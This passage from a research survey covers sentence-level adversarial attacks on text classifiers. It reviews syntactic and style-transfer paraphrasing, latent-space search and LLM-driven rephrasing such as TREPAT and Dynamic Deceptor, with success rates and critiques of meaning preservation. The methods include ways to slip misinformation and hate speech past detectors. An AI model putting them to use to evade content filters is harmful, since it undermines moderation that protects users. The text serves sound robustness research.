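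For each example, SCPN used ten templates drawn at random from its list of 20. The baseline used the ten most probable back-translations. An example counts as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. Three workers labelled each of 100 randomly chosen adversarial examples from each method, and the researchers compared these labels with the original ones. The last row of the table is the product of the first two.

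| | SST: SCPN | SST: back-translation | SICK: SCPN | SICK: back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples broken | 41.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% | 20.4% |
| Original label still correct, according to people | 77.1% | 68.1% | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| Rough share of examples with a valid attack | 32% | 14% | 26% | 17% |

The first row gives shares of all the examples, including those the classifier already got wrong before the attack. If the classifier was as accurate on these sentences as on the SST test set (83.1%), SCPN's attack success rate on sentiment was about 50%.

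By the rough estimate, SCPN found more than twice as many valid attacks as back-translation on SST, and about one and a half times as many on SICK. The product is only an estimate because the first row counts sentences, each of which may have up to ten adversarial paraphrases, while the second is based on individual paraphrases. If one review has nine valid adversarial paraphrases and another has a single invalid one, 90% of the paraphrases are valid but only half of the broken reviews have a valid attack, so the estimate is too high. It can also be too low, because a review with several adversarial paraphrases needs only one of them to be valid.

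The validity figures are uncertain too. With 100 examples for each, the gap between 77.1% and 68.1% could easily be due to chance, and so could the smaller gap in the other direction on SICK. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people also disagree with some labels of unaltered texts, so paraphrasing probably didn't cause all of the apparent 23% failure rate. The main evidence for SCPN's lead is therefore that it broke far more examples than back-translation on both tasks.

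The two methods also broke examples in different ways. Back-translation mostly replaced words, such as changing an actor's "frailty" to "weakness". SCPN rearranged "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", keeping nearly every word. Neither method received guidance from the classifier while generating paraphrases, and Iyyer and colleagues find it alarming that simple word changes could still break a fifth of the examples.

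### A correct label with a different meaning

The workers in the validity test checked only the labels, not whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. One successful SST attack starts from a review that calls a film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style". SCPN's version is "he 's filmed in a natural, unforced style", which drops "moody" and "heartbreaking". The review is still positive, so the attack can count as valid, but the praise is now about a man instead of the film.

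In inference tasks, the label depends on more of the content, so the SICK figure is somewhat better evidence about meaning. However, a paraphrase can still drop any detail that the second sentence doesn't mention without changing the label.

Bad examples can pass even careful label checks. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a set of test questions from 14 kinds of attack and hand-written tests, including SCPN and two other attacks that change structure. They kept an automatically generated example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on its label and that label matched the original one. In one printed example from a structural attack, the task is to decide whether two questions about learning mixed martial arts are equivalent. The first asked about starting at 26 and the second about starting at 24, so the correct answer was no. The attack rewrote the first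 as "You can learn MMA at 24?". A model that now calls the questions equivalent is arguably right, but the benchmark counts that answer as an error.

### Retraining on the paraphrases

Iyyer and colleagues also paraphrased the training sentences, using the same templates as in the attack, and retrained the classifiers on the enlarged sets.

| | SST: SCPN | SST: back-translation | SICK: SCPN | SICK: back-translation |
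|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples broken before | 41.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% | 20.4% |
| Examples broken after | 31.4% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 11.2% |
| Test accuracy before | 83.1% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Test accuracy after | 83.0% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 82.0% |

Training on SCPN's paraphrases made both classifiers harder to break while barely reducing their ordinary accuracy. On SST, training on back-translations did not make the classifier harder to break, and it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Iyyer and colleagues attribute this to the lack of structural variety in back-translations.

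Iyyer and colleagues note that they tested each classifier only on templates it had trained on, as with the retraining on rewrite rules. Even with that advantage, the retrained sentiment classifier still broke on nearly a third of the examples. More training cannot remove all of these errors, because some of the paraphrases change the correct answer.

### Changing the style

Later work on rewriting whole sentences often changed their style instead of controlling their exact grammar. Style covers both word choice and sentence structure, and it usually does not affect the correct label. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a style-transfer system called STRAP to make such changes in a black-box attack.

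STRAP's training data pairs sentences from many sources with neutral paraphrases written by a paraphrasing model. For each style, a separate version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned to turn the neutral sentences back into the originals. Each model can then rewrite new sentences in its own style. Qi and colleagues used five styles: Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets.

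The attack rewrites the input in these styles and sends the rewrites to the victim model. If several cause a wrong prediction, the attack keeps the one whose sentence vector is closest to the original's. If none does, it generates new versions with a different random seed, up to a limit of 50 queries. The table gives attack success rates against BERT.

| Task | SCPN | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|
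| Sentiment of short film reviews | 52.8% | 91.5% |
| Topic of news reports | 33.0% | 58.4% |
| Hate speech | 6.6% | 51.3% |

Style transfer also did better against two other models, reaching 96.2% on film reviews. Its adversarial reviews read more naturally. In attacks on BERT, an automatic checker found an average of 1.15 grammatical errors in its reviews, compared with 3.20 for SCPN.

Qi and colleagues took 200 adversarial film reviews from each attack and asked three annotators whether each review had the same sentiment as its original. The majority said yes for 49.5% of the style-transfer examples and 43% of SCPN's. Multiplying these shares by the success rates against BERT, as before, suggests that style transfer produces a valid attack for about 45% of reviews and SCPN for about 23%. Style transfer still leads, but about half of its successes are probably not model errors.

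The 43% for SCPN is far below the 77.1% that Iyyer and colleagues measured, also on SST. The judges' tasks differed, since one group compared sentiments and the other labelled the paraphrase alone. The victim model may matter too, because harmless rewording changes BERT's answers less often than an LSTM's, so a larger share of the texts that do change BERT's answer will be ones whose sentiment has really changed. SCPN attacks also vary. The version in the OpenAttack software library uses ten fixed templates, has neither of the original filters and returns the first paraphrase that changes the victim's answer.

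In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, the paraphrases keep the original's sentiment but lose its subject. The original recommends a film as an eye-opener for anyone unfamiliar with "hell houses", which are shows that some churches stage to frighten visitors away from sin. The tweet version fooled the victim model, and Qi and colleagues say it keeps the meaning. But it refers only to "the theatrical phenomenon of hell", and none of the other four versions mentions the houses either. Some styles also add content, as when biblical style turned a "stunning lyrical work" into "a mighty work of the lord".

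A film review in biblical English would also violate the non-suspicion constraint of Morris and colleagues in most settings. A review in the style of a tweet or song lyrics is less conspicuous.

The weak results on hate speech suggest a general limit on paraphrase attacks. Qi and colleagues guess that abusive words dominate the classifier's decision and are hard to replace. A paraphrase has to drop the slur to remove the strongest clue, but it may then no longer be hate speech. Later attacks have combined style transfer with other components. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes one that uses it to give an optimisation algorithm more candidates to search.

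### What newer language models replace

Later work has replaced several parts of SCPN. *ParaAMR* (2023) adapted BART, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, to the same task and found that it followed a parse better when trained on a newer collection of paraphrases. Researchers have also replaced the fixed list of templates with templates chosen for each sentence. *A Quality-based Syntactic Template Retriever for Syntactically-controlled Paraphrase Generation* (2023) compares several ways of choosing them, such as borrowing one from a paraphrase of a sentence with a similar structure.

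Controlling sentence structure through a prompt proved harder. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT five worked examples and asked it to paraphrase sentences into a given structure. They compared it with AESOP, a specialised model with 140 million parameters, by counting the edits needed to turn the top of each output's parse tree into the requested one.

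| Instructions | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no structure requested | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT, parse with an explanation in words | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT, example sentence to imitate | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| AESOP | 0.5 | 0.3 |

ChatGPT made almost no use of the parse, though it could imitate an example sentence to some extent. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, found a similar problem with GPT-4. Given a tree that fits "There is always a chance", GPT-4 wrote "There is clearly a big problem", but the tree has no place for the adjective "big".

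Their remedy doesn't change the language model. The model writes many sentences in parallel, and after each word a second program estimates how well each unfinished sentence fits the tree. The method copies the promising ones and drops the others. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the tree, this raised Llama 3 8B's score from 35 to about 93. The method writes new sentences, so a tester would have to add a way to preserve the meaning of an original sentence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their failures don't show that current models would fail.

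The part of SCPN that remains useful is choosing the sentence structure in advance. If every rewrite turns an active sentence into a passive one, the tester can count the errors for that change and use a parser to confirm that it took place. When a model fails on a free paraphrase, the tester knows only that some change in wording caused the failure. Recent tests use changes that are grammatical for the given sentence, and no longer force it into a frequent pattern. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests 23 language models with up to about 235 billion parameters on questions rewritten with passives and similar changes, which it keeps separate from synonym changes.

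*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) tested a language model on 1,000 fill-in-the-blank questions before and after changing their sentence structure by switching between active and passive, inserting relative clauses or moving phrases. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.3%, and the model changed its answer on 8.1% of the questions. This test was milder than SCPN's, which gave the classifier ten chances to fail on each sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning did not make the answers more stable, but adding a component that feeds a parse of the text into the model cut the share of changed answers to 1.7%.

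Training data may be one reason large models still make mistakes when sentence structure changes. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick associate certain sequences of parts of speech with certain topics, and partly rely on that association instead of the content. Replacing words with synonyms leaves these sequences intact, so a word substitution attack would rarely expose this reliance.

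## Searching a continuous space of sentence representations

Rewrite rules and parse templates fix the kind of change before the attack starts. Another approach allows any small change. Text has no obvious measure of a small change, so in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) turn each sentence into a vector in a continuous space, called a latent space. They then move a small distance from that vector and use a trained generator to write a sentence for the new one. Changing the vectors of single words alters every word at once, but here one vector represents the whole sentence, and every point in the space yields some sentence.

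### The generator and the inverter

The method starts with a text autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a sentence into a list of 300 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the sentence from that list. Most lists of 300 numbers don't correspond to a real sentence, so randomly changing the numbers could easily produce gibberish.

To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues add a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random vectors of 100 numbers into vectors like those the encoder produces. The critic learns to tell these from the encodings of real sentences, which forces the generator to make them more realistic.

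The generator only turns vectors into sentences, so the researchers also trained an inverter to map a given sentence back to its vector. They trained all these networks on sentences of up to ten words from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference.

Let f be the victim model. Let I(x) be the vector that the encoder and inverter assign to sentence x, and G(z) the sentence that the generator and decoder write for vector z. The adversarial example is x* = G(z*), where

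z* = argmin ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The vector z* is the one closest to the original sentence's vector among those whose sentences change the victim model's answer. The attack needs only that answer, not a confidence score. The formula has no term for meaning, so the method uses distance between vectors as a proxy for difference in meaning.

### Two ways to search

The simpler procedure, iterative stochastic search, first samples 100 random vectors at distances of up to 0.01 from the original, decodes them into sentences and queries the victim with each one. If none changes the answer, it samples another 100 at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. Once some sentences succeed, it returns the one whose vector is closest to the original. Finding an adversarial sentence at a distance of 0.26 takes about 2,600 queries.

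Hybrid shrinking search works inwards. Suppose it starts with 100 samples at distances between 0 and 1, and the closest success is at 0.6. It then samples between 0 and 0.6. If that produces a success at 0.3, it samples between 0 and 0.3. If no sample there succeeds, it raises the lower limit halfway, to 0.15, and samples the remaining range more densely. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, it samples thin layers just inside the smallest successful distance so far, and stops after a fixed number of failures in a row.

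Zhao and colleagues found the second procedure about four times as fast, with similar results. Both procedures rely on random samples, so either may miss a closer adversary.

### Better classifiers need longer steps

The researchers attacked three inference classifiers, changing only the second sentence of each pair. The table covers 1,260 test sentences, and its last column gives the share for which each classifier's adversary was the furthest of the three.

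| Classifier | Test accuracy | Mean distance to an adversary | Furthest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM, which also uses a parse | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distance can help rank classifiers even without labelled data. Their evidence for text comes from three classifiers, while their broader test used 80 classifiers of handwritten digits.

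They also ran a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses to each question. People called the adversarial sentence grammatical in 86% of responses for the LSTM and 78% for the TreeLSTM, and similar to the original in 81% and 58%. The researchers take this as support for their ranking, since the more accurate classifier needed larger changes. But this also means the attack preserves meaning worst against the best model, the one a tester would most want to examine. "Similar" is also a lenient standard, and the TreeLSTM's examples failed it in about four responses out of ten.

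### A man walks his dog, then wins a race

One test pair has the first sentence "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the second "The man is walking his dog". The correct answer is contradiction. The attack found a different rewrite of the second sentence for each classifier:

- For the average of word vectors, "The man is walking by the dog", which it judged to follow from the first sentence.
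- For the LSTM, "The person is walking a dog", with the same result.
- For the TreeLSTM, "A man is winning a race", which it judged neutral.

The LSTM's example is a fair paraphrase and exposes a real error. The TreeLSTM's example is not a paraphrase, because it has nothing to do with dogs. The original label may well still be correct, since a man at a grill is not winning a race either.

In another pair, even the label is doubtful after the attack. The first sentence describes a man walking among large trees, and the second, "The man is lost in the woods", is labelled neutral. The attack on the TreeLSTM changed the second sentence to "The man is lost in a bed", and the classifier switched to contradiction. That looks like the right answer, since a man in bed is not walking among trees.

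Sentences decoded from points near "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" keep the sentence type but change the details. They describe a man playing an acoustic guitar, an accordion or an elephant. This fits the training, which rewarded the generator for sentences that resemble the collection and never for preserving the meaning of a particular original.

Ribeiro and colleagues object in their paper on semantically equivalent adversaries that an example close in the latent space isn't guaranteed to have the same meaning as the original. They add that it is hard to train GANs to write good text. Sameer Singh is an author of both papers, and the later one measures equivalence with a translation-based score instead.

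Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method implicitly assumes a sentence keeps its class if the step is small enough, and that after a large step the result may appear to belong to another class. They argue that gradient attacks on images have the same limitation, and that the distance is still informative because a classifier that forces such large steps is more robust.

That reply works for ranking classifiers but not for collecting errors. The search continues until the classifier's answer changes, and even a perfect classifier changes its answer when the meaning changes enough, so the search would report an "adversary" for a model that never makes a mistake. The comparison with images also overstates the similarity. People can check by eye that a pixel change is unnoticeable, but no one has established a distance in this latent space below which the meaning is preserved.

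The method is sounder when the tester can judge the output against the new sentence, because an error then counts whether or not the new sentence means the same as the original. Zhao and colleagues searched for two-verb English sentences that Google Translate, as of October 2017, rendered in German with one verb missing. Starting from a sentence about people eating in a dim restaurant, they found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation left out the eating.

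### Why neighbours can be strangers

Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Educating Text Autoencoders* why the distance between two representations is such a weak guide to how similar the sentences are. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, and it can do this without placing similar sentences close together.

They demonstrate this with five random sequences of 50 zeros and ones. They made 100 noisy copies of each, flipping each digit with 20% probability. An autoencoder trained on these 500 sequences reproduced all of them perfectly, but its latent space mixed together copies of different originals. They also prove that, for a sufficiently powerful encoder and decoder, every one-to-one assignment of training sentences to a given set of vectors can achieve the same best score. In that case, the training objective does not favor an orderly assignment.

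The proof concerns an autoencoder closely related to the one Zhao and colleagues used, and it shows only that order is not guaranteed. The guitar sentences suggest that some order arises anyway, since a man is playing something in all of them.

Shen and colleagues propose deleting random words from each training sentence and having the autoencoder restore the original. Sentences with similar wording then tend to receive nearby vectors, because deletion can reduce them to the same text. Such sentences can still differ in meaning, as with "The food was good" and "The food was bad", which both become "The food was" when the last word is deleted.

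### Guided search with stronger autoencoders

Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, replace both the GAN and the random search. Their attack, S2B2, uses a variational autoencoder, which represents each sentence as a small cloud of vectors instead of a single point. The encoder is built on BERT and the decoder on GPT-2. In each round the attack samples 20 vectors, queries the victim with their sentences, and shifts the centre of the next samples in the direction that lowers a loss:

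L = max(0, log P(correct label) − log P(strongest wrong label)) + λ × D(x, x*)

The first term reaches zero when the victim model makes a mistake. Small steps in the latent space keep the new text x* close to the original x, but the first term does not limit their size. Moraffah and Liu therefore add D, an automatic measure of how far x* departs from x, to penalise texts that drift too far. The weight of this penalty is λ, and raising it increased similarity but lowered the success rate. An attack runs for at most 50 rounds and uses up to 1,000 queries.

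They also ran the GAN-based attack and SCPN, the template-based paraphraser, against BERT. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average similarity score from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Attack | News reports | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-based search | 70.2%, 0.62 | 44.6%, 0.51 | 38.6%, 0.48 |
| SCPN | 63.4%, 0.58 | 38.2%, 0.44 | 48.2%, 0.45 |
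| S2B2 | 81.2%, 0.72 | 62.2%, 0.65 | 66.9%, 0.71 |

S2B2 does best on both measures, though its objective rewards similarity. Moraffah and Liu suspect that GANs are unstable, so that a slight change in the vector can drastically change the meaning.

No people checked whether the meaning was preserved, and the score of 0.72 does not show whether it was, because Chiang and Lee found that this score mostly reflects how many words two texts share.

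In the same paper, when the attack did not use BERT's responses, its sentences still changed the label of 69.1% of news reports, and the GAN's changed 62.9%. BERT classifies about 95% of ordinary news reports correctly, so it is unlikely to misclassify two-thirds of faithful paraphrases. Many of these texts had probably changed topic or become garbled.

An attacker with access to the victim model's internals does not need to sample. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) uses the classifier's gradients to choose which direction to move a text's latent representation, then decodes the result. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) can also draw vectors at random to generate new texts of a chosen class. These texts have no original to be compared with, so the only check is whether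 they belong to that class.

### Latent search in 2025

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) applies latent search to models that receive a picture and a question and mark the object that answers the question. For example, a question might ask what a girl could be using to eat her dessert. The attack is designed to reduce the overlap between the marked area and the correct one.

The autoencoder, SONAR, has about a billion parameters and was developed from the translation model NLLB. Its training also pulled the vectors of sentences and their translations together, so the distance between vectors partly reflects meaning. The attack samples vectors near the original question's vector and uses reinforcement learning to shift the samples towards questions that do more damage. A penalty on the squared distance from the original vector discourages the samples from moving too far.

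The attack succeeds if the overlap falls by at least 10% of its original value and an automatic filter accepts the new question as a paraphrase. Against one widely used model, LISA 7B, it succeeded on 42.4% of examples from one dataset and 40.8% from another. A single paraphrase from the language model Qwen3 succeeded on about 25% of each dataset. However, the attack had a far larger budget, since its published settings of 100 rounds with 32 samples each allow 3,200 queries per example.

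The filter combines a language model's judgment with a similarity threshold and a check on capitals and final punctuation. Zinkovich and colleagues tested it on 310 hand-labelled pairs. It accepted 85% of the valid paraphrases, but only 67% of the pairs it accepted were valid. The evaluation then picks the accepted question that does the most damage, which favours questions whose meaning has changed. The true success rates are therefore probably lower than reported, but it is unclear by how much, because the 310 pairs came from several attacks.

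Zinkovich and colleagues acknowledge that neither their attack nor existing ones guarantee a valid paraphrase, and that some of the output may sound unnatural. They also found that one of the 768 numbers SONAR uses to represent a sentence has a correlation of −0.956 with the sentence's length. Making a sentence much shorter can therefore move it further from the original than the change in meaning alone would. Groups of paraphrases also became harder to separate as sentences grew longer.

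### Continuous searches that still swap words

Some attacks search a continuous space but never produce a new sentence structure. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces one called GBDA. For a text of n tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, GBDA keeps a table of n × V numbers, where V is the size of the vocabulary. These numbers set the probability of each token at each position.

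At first, the table puts nearly all the probability on the original tokens. The victim receives a weighted average of token vectors at each position, so the attack can use the victim's gradients to adjust the table smoothly. Penalties discourage unlikely word sequences and low similarity to the original. The attack then draws up to 100 texts from the finished table, stopping when one fools the victim.

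GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on news reports from 95.1% to 2.5%. But the table has one row per token, so the attack can only replace tokens, not insert, delete or move them, a restriction Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The output is still word substitution, with the usual faults. In one example, "no assigned value" for pesticide levels became "varying assigned value", which reverses the claim. In a news report, "personal computers" became "personal consumers".

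On the picture questions, GBDA succeeded on 8.4% and 12.6% of the examples for LISA 7B, far below the latent search. Zinkovich and colleagues suggest that GBDA's questions may be less natural because it replaces only tokens.

The "semantic spaces" in *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) are lists of allowed replacements for each token. One list holds misspellings, another holds WordNet synonyms, and the third holds neighbours from BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each context. For example, the neighbours of "experienced" include "encountered" when the word is a verb and "skilled" when it describes a salesperson. The attack uses gradients to move the token vectors, then picks the allowed replacement nearest to each new position. Wang and colleagues describe the method as a generalisation of word-level attacks.

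The third list does address a weakness of ordinary synonym lists, which mix up a word's senses. Using all three lists, SemAttack changed BERT's rating for 97.6% of Yelp reviews by altering 4.3% of the words. People still chose the correct rating for 93.9% of the altered reviews, compared with 95.6% of the originals. But their choice was easy, because they only had to pick between the correct rating and a wrong one, such as its opposite. The reviews have five possible ratings, so this test would not have detected a shift from one star to two.

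## Rephrasing by large language models

A latent-space attack needs a specially trained generator, and its sentences often drift from the original. A large language model can rephrase a text on request, usually in fluent language. In Zinkovich and colleagues' tests of latent search, a single paraphrase from Qwen3 succeeded on about a quarter of the examples. The attacker still has to find a rephrasing that changes the victim's answer within a realistic number of queries, and make sure it means the same as the original.

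### How TREPAT works

In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) present TREPAT, an attack on classifiers that detect misinformation. They object that word substitution often changes the meaning and can take thousands of queries for one text, far more than a social media platform would allow.

TREPAT first splits the text into pieces, because small language models tend to leave things out when they rephrase long sentences. It splits at line breaks and sentence ends, then at commas, colons, dashes and quotation marks if the resulting pieces have at least 60 characters. With shorter pieces, the model had too little context to preserve the meaning well.

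A language model then writes five rephrasings of each piece. The researchers tried six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, found only small differences between them, and chose OLMo 7B for its openness. They also compared six kinds of instruction, including requests to paraphrase and to simplify. Asking for a change of style worked best, with an informal style for news and encyclopedia text and a formal one for tweets.

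The third step breaks each rephrasing into separate edits. The paper's example is "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent". The model rephrased it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". An algorithm for computing edit distance compares the two sentences and finds three edits:

- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
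- "discontent" becomes "unease"

The first two replace several words at once, which an attack like BERT-Attack cannot do. TREPAT discards edits that only add or only delete words, because these often come from moving a phrase and make no sense alone. It also discards any edit that changes more than two-thirds of a piece or more than a third of the whole text.

Finally, TREPAT combines the edits. The three in the example give seven altered sentences: three with one edit, three with two, and one with all three. A news article has too many combinations to test, so TREPAT uses a beam search. It queries the victim with each new version and keeps the five that most reduce the victim's confidence in its original answer. It then adds another edit to each and repeats the process until the answer changes or it has used 50 queries. If it runs out of edits, the language model rephrases the best version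 so far.

### Whole rephrasings and separate edits

Przybyła and colleagues explain the third step by saying that a language model's rephrasings are usually not directly useful as adversarial examples, because they contain many changes while a good adversarial example may need only one. They also tested a simple version of TREPAT that sends whole rephrasings to the victim without splitting them. It changed the victim's answer more often than the full version in all 16 combinations of task and victim, but its texts were also less similar to the originals in all 16. Each extra edit can help sway the classifier, but it can also change the meaning.

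The four tasks are detecting propaganda in single sentences, checking claims against evidence, spotting rumours in Twitter threads, and recognising strongly partisan news articles. Each cell in the table shows how often the attack changed BERT's answer, followed by the average similarity from BLEURT, a model trained to score how closely one text matches another.

| Task and average length | BERT-Attack | BeamAttack | TREPAT, separate edits | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
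|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, 24 words | 34.6%, 0.72 | 24.0%, 0.78 | 38.7%, 0.71 | 56.3%, 0.54 |
| Fact-checking, 41 words | 30.9%, 0.76 | 10.1%, 0.90 | 44.4%, 0.82 | 64.4%, 0.73 |
| Rumours, 320 words | 5.3%, 0.53 | 3.6%, 0.88 | 14.2%, 0.87 | 17.1%, 0.69 |
| Partisan news, 709 words | 0% | 0% | 18.5%, 0.94 | 30.0%, 0.90 |

TREPAT's advantage grows with the length of the text, largely because of the 50-query limit. BERT-Attack uses one query per word just to rank the words, so on a 709-word article it runs out of queries before replacing any. Przybyła and colleagues therefore also ran a version of BERT-Attack that picks words in random order. This version changed BERT's answer on 11.0% of the news articles, with a similarity of 0.67.

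The next table compares BERT-Attack with TREPAT's separate edits against the other three victim models. BiLSTM is an older kind of neural network, and the two Gemma models are Google language models that the researchers trained for each task.

| Victim | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Partisan news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 47.6% v. 54.6% | 33.3% v. 57.5% | 6.3% v. 21.4% | 0% v. 20.8% |
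| Gemma 2B | 40.9% v. 49.3% | 31.9% v. 33.3% | 7.0% v. 17.8% | 0% v. 15.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 36.3% v. 39.2% | 33.1% v. 34.1% | 7.2% v. 18.3% | 0% v. 12.8% |

On fact-checking, TREPAT's lead nearly disappeared against the Gemma models. On partisan news, the random-order version of BERT-Attack changed Gemma 2B's answer more often (27.8%) than either version of TREPAT, again with much lower similarity. BeamAttack never did better than BERT-Attack within 50 queries. The larger victim models were not consistently harder to fool than BERT.

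Przybyła and colleagues rank the attacks by a combined score, which multiplies success by similarity in meaning and by similarity in characters. Character similarity, like other measures of shared wording, penalizes whole rephrasings. One of the two versions of TREPAT had or tied for the highest score in 15 of the 16 combinations.

The limit of 50 queries is based on an estimate that platforms accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user. Both versions of TREPAT clearly beat the word substitution attacks at limits of 10, 50 and 100 queries. BeamAttack, which was designed without a query limit in mind, performed well only at 250. The researchers ran it with its smallest settings and expect that further tuning would improve its results under tight limits. TREPAT's lead therefore holds only for an attacker with few queries.

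### Two linguists compare the results

Przybyła and colleagues also used human judges, because automatic similarity scores had agreed poorly with human judgement in an earlier shared task on such attacks. For each of the 16 combinations of task and victim model, they compared TREPAT with the best word substitution attack, which was BERT-Attack in seven combinations, its random-order version in eight and BeamAttack in one. They sampled 20% of the cases in which both attacks had succeeded, which gave 350 texts.

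The judges were two linguists, one a native speaker of English and the other with certified proficiency. They saw the original and the two altered versions, labelled A and B in random order, with the changes highlighted. They did not know which attack had produced each version. For each text, they chose the version that better preserved the meaning and the version that seemed more natural, defined as fluent, grammatical and authentic. They could answer "both" or "neither", but were encouraged to choose one even if the difference was small. For fact-checking, they were told to treat a changed fact, such as a number, as a serious fault.

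The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT, among the cases with a clear preference.

| | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Partisan news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAT better preserves the meaning | 63.6% | 65.8% | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| TREPAT is more natural | 52.5% | 40.5% | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| Texts sampled | 165 | 100 | 41 | 44 |

The linguists judged that TREPAT preserved meaning better than word substitution in all four tasks. They rated the two about equally natural, except in fact-checking, where they preferred the word substitutions. Both linguists judged the same quarter of the texts, and where both made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. Two people choosing at random between two texts would agree half the time, so the naturalness results are weak evidence.

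The comparison shows only that TREPAT's examples usually preserve the meaning better than a rival's, so they may still change it. It also covers only texts on which both attacks succeeded, which leaves out most of the long articles.

The printed examples show why TREPAT preserved meaning best. One sentence said the Guardian newspaper "rowed back" its certainty about "verified facts". TREPAT changed these words to "it revised" and "confirmed data", which is clumsy but close in meaning, while BERT-Attack changed "Guardian" to "forward". In a claim about a 1986 film, TREPAT repeated the word "american", and BERT-Attack changed the year to 1987.

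In another fact-checking example, the claim was that Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the evidence was that they had selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT overwrote the team's name in the evidence with a repeated phrase. Przybyła and colleagues present this as unnatural repetition, but the change also leaves the evidence with no mention of the team, so a classifier may have good reason to change its verdict.

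### Other ways to divide the work

TREPAT relies on the victim model's confidence scores, which few deployed services reveal. Other attacks that use language models need less information from the victim model. They differ in what generates the new text and what checks its meaning.

PromptAttack, published in 2024, has the victim model write its own adversarial examples by following fixed instructions to add typing errors, swap synonyms or paraphrase. Przybyła and colleagues point out that this does not work against a content filter that the attacker cannot instruct and that may not generate text at all.

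*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) sends the victim model no queries before the final attempt. Instead, it uses a small substitute classifier, trained for the same task on different data. The attack keeps half of the original text and has GPT-2 write the rest, which is closer to continuing the text than to paraphrasing it. Before each new word, the attack adjusts GPT-2's internal state to push the substitute classifier toward an error.

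*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes Dynamic Deceptor, an attack that uses one language model for every step. The model explains the victim's prediction, writes instructions for avoiding it, follows them, and scores the result for similarity from 1 to 10. If the attempt fails, the model tries again using that information.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) attacks systems that look up evidence and then judge a claim true or false. One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first's instructions after each failed attempt.

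| Attack | Writer | Check on meaning | Feedback from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAT | OLMo 7B | Limits on the size of edits | Confidence scores, 50 queries |
| PromptAttack | The victim itself | Cap on changed words, similarity score | None that guides later attempts |
| Q-FAKER | GPT-2 | None, but half the text stays | None |
| Dynamic Deceptor | GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B | The same model | Predicted label, up to 8 rounds |
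| Agentic rewriting | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and two similarity scores | True or false, 10 queries |

Results cannot be compared across attacks because the tasks and victim models differ. Q-FAKER's success against BERT ranged from 0.7% on one set of spam messages to 54.6% on one set of texts containing sensitive information. Four people rated 50 of its texts from each of two datasets. Their average scores for preserving meaning were 3.84 and 3.82 out of 5, just below the threshold that Morris and colleagues proposed. The raters' accuracy in labelling the texts fell only slightly, from 84% to 82% on one dataset and from 97% to 94% on the other. When Na and colleagues kept less than half of each text, success rose but similarity dropped sharply.

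Sultana and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 47% to 97% of the examples against GPT-4o, depending on the dataset, and on 61% to 100% against Llama. PromptAttack never succeeded on more than 1.15% of them, even with its filters switched off. Sultana and colleagues conclude that newer models resist small, unguided changes. However, as the next part explains, many of Dynamic Deceptor's successes are probably not errors by the victim model.

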